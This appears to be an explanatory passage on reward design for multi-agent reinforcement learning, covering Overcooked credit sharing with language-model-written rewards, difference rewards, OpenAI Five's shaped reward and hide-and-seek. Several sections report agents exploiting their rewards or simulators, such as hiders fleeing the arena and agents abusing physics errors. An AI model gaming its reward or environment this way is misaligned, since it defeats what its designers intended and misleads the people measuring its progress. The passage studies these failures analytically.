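The language model developed its reward by revising the built-in one in steps. To guide it, Urgun and Gungor measured how much more a chef would earn from an invalid action than from standing still. A positive gap encourages the invalid action. Each row below comes from one training run, and all runs used the same random seed.

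| Reward | Gap for starting an incomplete soup | Gap for collecting an invalid soup | Return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid actions | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Gap for collecting soup corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
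| Gap corrected and supplier credited for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Penalizing invalid actions eliminated bad soups only because the chefs stopped delivering soup altogether. They had learned to make almost nothing but one-onion soups, and the penalties gave the supplier no new reason to pass onions. The return rose to 110.7 once the model added shared credit for placing ingredients. The reward still slightly favoured collecting an invalid soup at that stage, but this did little harm.

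Along with sharing the credit, the model added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, so the table alone doesn't prove that sharing caused the jump. The 4.5-and-1.5 test does isolate the effect of sharing. The manual reward allows the opposite comparison, because it shares the credit but still rewards collecting any soup. Chefs trained on it delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, along with more than three good ones. Rewarding bad soup wasted some of the chefs' time in this kitchen, but they almost never cooperated when the supplier went unrewarded.

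### Rewards written by people and by a language model

Urgun and Gungor mainly tested whether measurements like these help a language model write better rewards. They used one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in three set-ups. In the "Eureka pattern", named after an earlier method, the model received training statistics for its previous attempts and wrote new reward code without using tools. In the other two, it worked as an agent that could inspect files, analyse data and run short training tests, with the incentive measurements in one set-up and without them in the other. Each figure below is an average over five training runs on new seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

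| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 |
| Manual, shared in the kitchens | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Model, Eureka pattern | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Model with tools | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
| Model with tools and measurements | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

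The model with measurements came first in all three tasks, but in Forced Coordination its lead over the manual reward is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the difference, −8.8 to 50.3, includes zero. When Urgun and Gungor trained the winning reward on five other seeds for the credit test, it scored about 68, close to the manual reward's 65.6. With twice as much training, its average rose to 168.0, still the highest, but the intervals for its difference from each of the three alternatives then included zero.

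The model with tools but no measurements scored below the manual reward in Forced Coordination. It started from the built-in shaping, which rewards only the acting chef, whereas the Eureka version started from the manual reward, in which a person had already shared the credit. Any difference between these two versions therefore reflects their starting points as well as their methods. The two tool-using versions started from the same place, so the gap between their scores (37.3 without measurements and 87.2 with them) is better evidence that the measurements helped, though Urgun and Gungor ran each reward search only once. Each search could also use up to six times the computation of one training run, and nobody used a similar amount to tune the manual reward.

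The model-written rewards had a much clearer advantage in Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef has a complete kitchen and the two share a pair of central pots. All three searches there started from the manual reward and finished at least 150 points above it. The measurements added little, because even without them the model wrote terms to deal with incomplete soups.

In the foraging task, two agents have 50 steps to collect three pieces of food on a 10 × 10 grid, and each piece takes both agents to lift. Each agent earned the manual reward by getting closer to the food nearest to it. Agents trained with this reward learned faster, and their average score over the course of training was nearly twice that of agents trained on the task reward alone. Their final score was no better, at 0.664 against 0.704, though that small deficit could easily be chance.

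When two agents walk to different pieces of food, each gets closer to food that it can't lift alone. The manual reward averaged 0.056 on steps that took the team away from a common target, but only 0.031 on steps towards one. It was a discounted difference in distance, much like potential-based shaping, which doesn't ensure that agents reach a good equilibrium. The model's revised reward gave −0.010 for steps away from a common target and 0.086 for steps towards one. Agents trained with it collected all the food in 75 percent of episodes, compared with 43 percent under the manual reward.

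### Crediting each agent with what it added

Urgun and Gungor's model found the supplier's share by trial and error. A difference reward calculates each agent's credit from the team's result. If z describes what all the agents did and G(z) is the team's score, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i).

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. They apply it to routers that choose paths for data packets. Suppose router X can send a packet through A, at a cost of 5, or through B, which router Y is already using. B costs 1 if it carries one packet and 4 per packet if it carries two.

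| X's choice | X's own cost | Total cost | Total cost without X | Difference reward for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 1 | −7 |

If X minimizes its own cost, it chooses B and raises the cost of Y's packet. With the difference reward, it chooses A, which gives the lower total cost. In general, a change in agent i's behaviour alone changes Dᵢ and G by exactly the same amount, because the subtracted score, G(z without i), doesn't depend on what agent i does.

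A team reward has that property too, since each agent receives G, but the difference reward is less noisy. If a thousand other packets are crossing the network, their costs may vary by hundreds of points from one moment to the next, so with a team reward X can hardly detect that its own choice made a difference of 2. Most of those costs appear in both terms of Dᵢ and cancel. In a test where agents had to spread their visits to a bar over the week, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* found that both rewards led to the best result, but agents on the team reward needed 1,250 simulated weeks, five times as long as agents on a difference-type reward.

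For a proper soup in Forced Coordination, G is 20. Removing either the supplier or the cook would reduce it to 0, so each chef receives 20. The credits can add up to more than the team's reward because they are meant to guide learning, not to divide a fixed sum. The supplier would no longer go unrewarded, and neither chef would receive anything for a one-onion soup. But difference rewards based only on deliveries would still be 0 until the chefs delivered their first soup, so they would not replace shaping here.

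Difference rewards can also be zero when an agent has done something useful. In the foraging task, an agent that reaches food alone adds nothing until its partner arrives. If three robots push a box that needs only two, removing any one of them leaves the result unchanged, so all three receive nothing for a successful push.

The larger practical problem is finding out what would have happened without the agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this usually takes a simulator and a separate simulation for each agent. The designer also has to choose what the agent does instead, such as standing still, and there may be no obvious default. Their alternative, COMA, trains a neural network called a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action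 minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, with each action weighted by how likely the agent was to choose it. COMA beat the similar methods they compared it with in fights from the computer game StarCraft.

A later test favours the exact calculation. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight simulated firefighting agents with the same algorithm and changed only the feedback. The score measures how long the map's cells burned, so lower is better.

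| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward, calculated by replaying the step | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward outperformed each alternative in all eight pairs of runs. The local reward resembles Overcooked's built-in shaping in that it goes to whichever agent acted. Two agents that treat the same cell both receive it, as does an agent that treats a cell that wasn't going to burn in that step. An agent receives the difference reward only for burning that it prevented.

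When replaying a step, Moghaddasi had to reproduce the fire's random events exactly. With independent random draws, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger, and almost half of the credits were negative even though treating a cell can never increase the fire. The replay also covers only one step, so an agent that clears a strip gets no credit at that step for stopping the fire ten steps later.

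The critics predicted the team's return well, but they did poorly because credit is a small difference between two large predictions. If a prediction is typically wrong by 1 point and the choice of action changes the return by 0.1, the difference between predictions is mostly error. Moghaddasi compared four critics' credits with replays to the end of the episode and found the credits 9 to 42 times too large. The policies of half the agents trained this way had also stopped changing, but preventing this still left the agents slightly worse than those trained on the shared reward.

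### One reward for everyone, and the lazy agent

A single team reward ensures that the supplier is rewarded whenever the team is, but an idle agent also receives the full reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and its teammate then learns to do very little.

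In one example, a two-player football team is rewarded for goals, and one player happens to become the better scorer. The team then scores less often when the weaker player shoots than when the better player does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot, gets no practice and never improves. The reward is correct, and a team with two good scorers would earn more of it, but the weaker player would first have to go through a period of mistakes that lower the team's reward. Sunehag and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a single central learner to control both agents in simple mazes. One agent became active while the other stayed idle, because the idle agent's exploration got in the active agent's way and lowered the team's reward.

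Value decomposition keeps the team reward but learns to divide up its predicted value. Each agent has its own network, which estimates a value Qᵢ from what that agent has observed and the action it is considering. During training, the algorithm adds these values together and adjusts all the networks so that the sum matches the team's return:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

The networks are trained without labels showing which agent earned which reward. If points tend to arrive when agent 2 has just picked something up, agent 2's network can best predict them, and its value rises. After training, the agents can act separately, because the sum of their values is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action.

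Sunehag and colleagues tested this in a game called Fetch, where the team gets 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it brings the object back. The learned values mostly separated the two agents' contributions, and agent 2's value rose just before its deliveries. Across seven tasks, decomposition did much better than a central controller or independent learners. But in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, where the agents easily block each other, one of them still became lazy unless both used the same network weights, which let each use what the other learned. Adding a label for each agent's role allowed the pair to learn the task perfectly.

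A sum of one value per agent can represent only some kinds of teamwork. In the climbing game, changing the row player's action from 2 to 1 raises the payoff by 41 if the column player plays 1 and lowers it by 37 if the column player plays 2. In a sum, the change would be the same in both cases, so no sum can reproduce the game's payoffs. Sunehag and colleagues nevertheless expected their method, which uses such a sum, to ease the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier had found in this game.

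A well-known successor, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible formula in which the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) explains that this still excludes some tasks. The climbing game is one of them, because QMIX needs each agent's ranking of its actions to stay the same whatever the others do, and the row player's better action depends on what the column player does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that loosen the restriction, including QTRAN, which is harder to optimize, and QPLEX, which is more complex.

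Decomposition also needs some reward to divide. If the chefs never deliver a soup, the networks have only zero rewards to train on, so decomposition would probably need shaping as well in Forced Coordination. Where the team does earn rewards, decomposition may be unnecessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites StarCraft benchmarks on which agents that share network weights and learn independently, using only the team reward, perform as well as methods that estimate individual contributions.

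## Dota 2 and hide-and-seek: a detailed reward and a minimal one

The kitchen rewards had only a few terms each, and most of the trouble came from which chef received them. In 2019, OpenAI completed two much larger projects with opposite approaches to writing a reward. One group of researchers trained agents to play the video game Dota 2 on a reward with 21 hand-set terms. Another trained agents to play hide-and-seek on a rule that fits in one sentence. Both sets of agents became very good at their games and did things nobody had planned.

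In Dota 2, two teams of five players start in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", the main building in the enemy base. Weak computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, march from each base towards the other. Heroes collect gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and grow stronger as they do. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time.

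*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which played with five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. It learned by self-play over ten months, playing 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games before the end. It played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy.

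### Twenty-one terms

Berner and colleagues wanted to maximize their chance of beating professional players. A win comes at most once per match, so they added rewards for things Dota players generally regard as progress. They chose these rewards at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. About half of the rewards are listed below.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
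|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Damaging the enemy ancient | 5 × the fraction of its health removed | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2, up or down | The hero concerned |
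| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

The designers deducted 0.6 points for killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own, and they thought those rewards alone were too large. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, the hero receives 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6 points, rather than the 2.2 it would receive without the deduction. dfarhi (2018) says in *Dota Reward Function*, an early note on the project, that the total for a kill remains positive.

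Checking reward terms one at a time can therefore mislead, because an agent learns from the sum of all the terms an event triggers. The same was true of the one-onion soup in Overcooked.

The health reward falls faster as the hero gets closer to dying. Dropping from full health to half reduces the reward by about 0.56 points, while dropping from half to zero reduces it by about 1.44. A hero that heals gets the points back, so it can't gain reward by repeatedly getting hurt and recovering. But a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees don't apply.

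OpenAI adjusted these numbers in two ways before the heroes received them. One is to subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Suppose both teams spend a minute killing creeps in separate parts of the map, and every hero earns 1 point. Without the subtraction, all ten heroes benefit from leaving each other alone, and since the same network plays both sides, it might well learn to avoid fighting. With the subtraction, every hero gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a team gains only by doing better than its opponents.

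The subtraction also rewards defence. When a team loses an outer tower, each of its heroes loses the 2.25 points that each enemy hero gains. A team that saves the tower avoids that loss, so the designers didn't need a separate term for defending.

The other adjustment deals with time. Heroes grow so strong during a match that the late stages produce far more gold and kills than the early ones. If the rewards stayed the same, training would concentrate on the end of the match and neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues multiply each reward, except the one for winning, by

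0.6^(T/10 minutes),

where T is the time since the match began. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.13 after forty.

The reward for winning doesn't shrink, so it also becomes more important relative to the other rewards. Its 5 points are worth the same as 833 gold at the start of the game and about 6,400 gold after forty minutes. dfarhi describes a 2018 version in which the factor applied to every reward, so a slow win would have earned much less than a quick one.

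Even so, heroes can collect many thousands of gold in a long match, so most of the reward OpenAI Five trained on came from proxies for winning. These proxies evidently worked well. OpenAI reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9 percent of games against the version from the previous August, which had lost both its matches at the game's main tournament. OpenAI had barely changed the reward in between, so the reward's design can't have been the reason the earlier version was weaker.

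### Team spirit

If each hero kept its own rewards, it would gain by taking a kill that was more useful to a teammate. Early versions of the bots did steal kills from each other. OpenAI therefore mixed each hero's reward with the team's average, using a setting between 0 and 1 that it named team spirit and wrote as τ:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over all five heroes, and r_i is the reward hero i receives. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn 0, so the average is 0.2.

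| τ | Hero that earned the point | Each teammate | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Changing τ can change the heroes' choices, even though it doesn't change the team's total reward for a given outcome. Suppose a hero can either take a kill worth 1 point or leave it to a teammate who would earn 1.5 from it. Taking it gives the hero 1 − 0.8τ, and leaving it gives the hero 0.3τ. Leaving the kill always earns the team more, but it earns the hero more only if τ is above about 0.91.

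Although that is a reason to set τ to 1 from the beginning, OpenAI Five started at 0.3 and finished at 1. Berner and colleagues agree that full sharing is the right goal, but with τ = 1 a hero receives a fifth of everything its four teammates earn, which makes it hard for an untrained hero to learn whether its own attack helped. A low τ gives each hero a clearer signal while it learns to move, fight and collect gold.

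Small training runs support starting with a low τ. Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random player scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 percent of games. Up to a rating of about 125, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest. By 150 to 175, agents with τ = 0.5 did. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these runs stopped too early to test that.

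Another run suggests that full sharing wasn't essential. After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the network. Rerun's τ rose from 0.3 to only 0.8, yet it won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. This doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun, unlike OpenAI Five, didn't have to adapt to ten months of changes to the game and its own network.

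In the divided Overcooked kitchen, rewarding only the chef that acted corresponds to τ = 0, and the split that worked, 4.5 and 1.5 points, corresponds to τ = 0.5. Dota heroes can start at a low τ because each can earn gold, experience and health without help, whereas the chef who supplied the onions earned nothing for passing them.

Raising τ also changes how a hero should weigh one event against another. Dying subtracts 1 point from a hero's reward at τ = 0 but only 0.2 at τ = 1, because the other 0.8 is split among its teammates. Destroying an outer tower gives every hero 2.25 points at any τ. If nothing else were at stake, a hero would accept up to two deaths to destroy a tower at τ = 0 and up to eleven at τ = 1. Eleven is the right number for the team, because the tower adds 11.25 points to the team's total reward and each death subtracts 1.

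### What went wrong along the way

Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and human teams usually spread out to collect gold from all of them. At one stage, OpenAI's bots instead tended to move as a group of five in a single lane and fight anyone they met. This earned more reward in the short term but less over the match, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes. The bots had therefore failed to learn to spread out, even though the reward already favoured it.

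The researchers responded with the penalty for being in the wrong lane. Each training game assigned every hero to a random subset of the lanes and subtracted 0.15 points from its reward for each second it spent outside them early in the match. A hero lost slightly more reward from seven seconds in the wrong lane than from dying. A penalty this large could have made the bots play badly in matches where leaving a lane was the right decision. But the heroes could observe their assignments, and in real matches the engineers assigned every hero to all three lanes, so the penalty no longer applied.

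Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments helped little. The bots might have learned to spread out anyway. The designers had added the reward term to fix behaviour they had observed, but they couldn't know how little it helped until they ran the comparison.

They dealt with a similar problem by changing the game instead. Roshan is a powerful monster that stays at a fixed place on the map. Agents that attacked it early in training always lost, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. The final reward includes 5 points per hero for the prize Roshan drops, but agents that never attack Roshan can't discover this. During training, the researchers randomized Roshan's health between zero and its full value, so some early attacks succeeded. Agents in the climbing game learn to avoid their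 best action in much the same way.

In Rerun, the agents' reward and skill both fell as they began to use Divine Rapier, a very powerful item that a hero drops on death and an enemy can then pick up. The decline reinforced itself. When the researchers banned the item, skill continued to improve. Since reward and skill fell together, the agents weren't exploiting a flaw in the reward.

Berner and colleagues suspect that Divine Rapier made rewards swing so much that the network could no longer predict them reliably. The original OpenAI Five had coped with the item, perhaps because the researchers introduced it only after τ had reached 1. At τ = 1, all heroes share the rewards from a rapier equally, whichever teammate holds it. At a lower τ, each hero's reward depends much more on who holds it. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

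An accident during debugging gave the best direct evidence that the written reward didn't fully match winning. A member of the team replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original, while its shaped reward stayed roughly the same. Changing the same parameters in other random directions always made the agent worse, and the researchers don't know why setting them to zero helped. They think training had failed to find the improvement because it hardly affected the reward.

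The reward includes only a few points for winning. Once the enemy's reward is subtracted, a hero gets 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, so raising the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.5 points to the average. At the start of a match, a hero gets the same amount for 83 gold. A small loss elsewhere in the reward could easily cancel or hide the gain, so two agents can earn the same average reward although one of them wins more often. In this case the difference was modest, and it didn't stop OpenAI Five from beating the world champions.

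A bug in the reward also did surprisingly little harm. OpenAI (2018) revealed that the version that first beat amateur teams had been training with a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the maximum for a hero. In a forum comment in *jsevillamol's Shortform*, jsevillamol cited this as evidence against the idea that optimisation always magnifies small errors in a reward, but called it far from conclusive and suggested distorting rewards on purpose to see when behaviour breaks down.

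The level-25 bug is a weak test because heroes reach that level only late in a long match, so an agent that wins quickly may never encounter the penalty. The one-onion soup in Overcooked was much easier to reach, and the reward for it dominated what the chefs learned. The harm an error does probably depends on both its size and how often agents encounter it during training.

### Rewarding only the win

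In a small run, Berner and colleagues rewarded agents only for winning, which avoids a gap between the reward and winning. The agents reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. A hand-written bot that could beat human beginners scored about 100, so the trained agents would have beaten it nearly every time. The agents learned much more slowly than those trained with the shaped reward and played the opening less well, but they learned to coordinate their fights near the end of the match.

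For the run that rewarded only winning, the researchers also had to raise the discount factor, which lengthened the reward horizon from the shaped runs' 180 seconds or so to one hour. With a 180-second horizon, a win 30 minutes away is worth less than 0.01 percent of its full value, so a hero's decisions in the opening would have had almost no effect on its return. A one-hour horizon raises the figure to about 60 percent. The shaped runs could use a short horizon because rewards for gold, kills and towers arrive within minutes of the decisions that lead to them.

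The agents were able to learn partly because almost every Dota match produces a winner. A match continues until one ancient falls, and the creeps keep attacking even if the heroes wander aimlessly. Football teams trained on goals alone, by contrast, can go whole matches without scoring. In self-play the two sides are also about equally good, so a beginner wins about half its games, whereas a beginner facing a strong football bot mostly concedes goals.

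An earlier one-on-one experiment had a similar result. OpenAI found that agents rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly than agents with the shaped reward, and stopped improving for a while midway through training. They reached a rating of 70, around the level of semi-professional players, while OpenAI's best bot with the shaped reward reached 90.

Some of the shaping may only have saved time. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its 1v1 bot "creep blocking", in which a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them down. A team member later left a 2v2 model training without that reward while he was on holiday, and it had learned to creep block by the time he came back.

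OpenAI may still have needed the shaped reward to beat the world champions. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254, about a hundred points above the agents trained only on winning. Small runs with the shaped reward got past 175. Nobody trained an agent on wins alone at full scale, and Berner and colleagues say the extra reward terms were important for successful training.

### One sentence for hide-and-seek

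*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) uses a far shorter reward. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, and with boxes and ramps that agents can move and lock in place. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite.

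The hide-and-seek reward has no terms for touching boxes, building shelters or climbing ramps. It is minimal but dense. After the preparation period, agents receive +1 or −1 at each of the remaining 144 steps, and even agents that move at random sometimes see each other. The reward for winning a Dota match is just as simple, but it arrives only once in roughly 20,000 steps. Shaping is much easier to avoid when the real goal can be measured at every step.

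The rest came from competition, as each team's successful strategy gave the other team a reason to counter it. The episode counts in this table come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and walls |
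| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the fort and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| Almost 390 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort |
| About 458 million | Hiders | Lock the boxes before the seekers can use them |

Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks that the agents create for each other. It depends on the same non-stationarity that causes problems for cooperating agents. A fort works well until the seekers learn to use ramps, which makes the hiders' estimate of its value out of date. In hide-and-seek, these changes kept giving the losing team something new to learn.

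It also makes progress hard to measure from the reward. The two teams' rewards are exact opposites, so when one team improves, the other's score falls even if that team has forgotten nothing. Both teams could average 0 whether they play badly or brilliantly. The researchers had to watch the games and track the movement of boxes and ramps to see what had changed.

The hide-and-seek reward was short, but the environment took much of the design work that went into the reward in Dota 2. Baker and colleagues had to design an arena with useful objects, let agents lock them, and give the hiders time to build. When they made the arenas less varied from game to game, fewer of the strategies appeared. According to OpenAI's account, agents trained with less data in each update never learned to defend against ramps in the time allowed.

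Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use the objects without an opponent. They trained some agents with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Those agents moved the boxes around, but with no obvious purpose. When the researchers defined new situations in more detail, the agents interacted with the objects less. A box can have many new positions, but few are useful in hide-and-seek, where a box helps only if it blocks a seeker's view or helps a seeker get past a wall.

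### Was box surfing a fault?

The researchers had expected the seekers to use ramps and the hiders to lock the ramps away. They thought training was finished at that point, so box surfing surprised them. An agent in the simulator moves by applying a force to its own body, and it can do this even when it isn't standing on the ground. If it stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too, so a seeker can ride around the arena high enough to see over the walls.

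The reward worked as intended, since seekers are supposed to find hiders and box surfing helps them do that. The environment let agents do something that a person standing on a real box couldn't, but whether that counts as a fault depends on the environment's purpose. Baker and colleagues wanted to find out whether competition would lead agents to discover new uses for objects. Box surfing was a success by that measure, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that "it was exciting when it did" happen. If they had been training a warehouse robot, box surfing would have been useless, and they would have had to correct the physics.

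Other surprises are easier to call faults. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists several that OpenAI reported. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran out of the play area, away from the seekers. This works very well under the one-sentence reward, but it isn't the game the researchers intended. They added a penalty for going too far outside the arena, so the final reward had a second term. A wall around the arena would have solved the problem without changing the reward.

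The hiders also exploited the way the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both tricks rely on errors in the physics, so the natural remedy is to correct the physics. The researchers could have added a penalty for each trick instead, but the reward function would have grown longer with every discovery, and they could only have penalized the tricks they had noticed.

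Opponents sometimes limit the damage from an exploit. Box surfing worked until the hiders learned to lock the boxes. But opponents can respond only if the game allows it, and seekers can't use a ramp that has left the arena. Neither team gains anything by keeping the physics realistic. Self-play makes agents robust to tricks their opponents use, and it encourages both teams to look for more.

Whether a reward is misspecified can depend on what its designers wanted. Suppose they added food for the hiders to collect, hoping the hiders would build a fort around it, but the hiders trapped the seekers instead and could then eat freely. The reward would be misspecified if the designers wanted agents that build forts, since trapping the seekers would be at least as good a way to earn it, but not if they only wanted the hiders to eat safely.

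The same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether a reward with more terms would have been better. Rewarding the hiders for each box in a fort would probably have produced forts sooner, but it would also have given them a reason to keep building after the seekers had learned to climb in, when locking the ramps was more urgent. Nobody could have written a term for box surfing, because nobody had thought of it. The Dota designers had less need for such surprises, since decades of human play had already shown them what progress in that kind of game looks like.

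### Testing the skills outside the game

A hider that builds a fort appears to understand objects and shelter. Baker and colleagues tested this by giving trained agents five other tasks in a similar world: counting objects that had passed out of sight, locking a box and returning to where they started, locking several boxes in the right order, moving boxes onto marked positions, and building a shelter around an object. The agents received some further training on each task, with a separate reward for each. The researchers compared them with agents first trained using count-based exploration and with agents trained from scratch.

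The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but not dramatically, and they didn't learn them much faster. OpenAI points out that these agents could clearly move objects precisely enough to build a shelter, because they did it in every game, but they couldn't readily apply that skill to a different task after a small amount of training. The researchers suspect that the network hadn't stored moving a box as a skill separate from the rest of hiding from seekers.

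Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour looked humanlike but that their knowledge might not be organized in a humanlike way. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who wasn't involved, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to produce the general problem-solving of humans and other animals. Hundreds of millions of games made the agents extremely good at hiding and seeking in that arena, but nothing in their training rewarded them for learning to build in ways that would be useful elsewhere.

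## Harvest, Cleanup and pricing: when each agent has its own reward

The heroes on a Dota 2 team share one goal, and hiders and seekers have opposite goals. Many situations fall in between. The owners of fishing boats on the same lake each want a large catch, but they all need some fish to be left alive. If every owner trains an agent on its own boat's catch, the agents may empty the lake even though each reward correctly describes its owner's interest.

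Social scientists call this a social dilemma. In the simplest version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions for a dilemma:

- R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
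- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear) or both: a player has a reason to defect.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 4 and the other gets S = 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3.

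A fishing boat has no single "defect" action, because overfishing consists of many small decisions. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperative or defecting. They choose a set of each, let the policies play each other in a Markov game, and use the average returns as R, P, T and S. If these returns meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can shoot each other with a beam that temporarily removes the target. Shooting earns no reward directly, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents learned to shoot more when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks also shot more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, the harder skill is hunting together, and larger networks led to more cooperation, so making agents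 better at learning can help or harm the group.

### Harvest

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the game now known as Harvest in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents walk around an orchard and receive 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples grow back only near other apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which an empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5 percent chance of growing a new one at each step. With one apple nearby, the chance is 0.5 percent, so the average wait rises from 20 steps to 200. A patch that agents have picked clean stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps.

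Suppose leaving the last apple in a patch yields three apples later. A lone agent should leave it. But if five agents would share the later apples equally, each can expect only 0.6 of an apple from waiting. Each does better by picking the last apple now, which leaves the group with two fewer apples.

A lone agent in Perolat and colleagues' experiments did learn to harvest sustainably. To describe what happened in groups, the researchers needed more than one number. Their measures included:

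- **Collective return:** the total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps.
- **Equality:** 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. Equal returns give 1, and returns of 6, 3 and 0 give 1 − 24/54 = 0.56.
- **Sustainability:** the average step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady picking over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while picking everything in the first 200 gives about 100.

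For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents picked apples inefficiently and plenty remained. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode, and collective return and sustainability both collapsed. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Each agent had learned to pick apples quickly because doing so increased its own reward, and no agent could have saved the orchard by holding back on its own.

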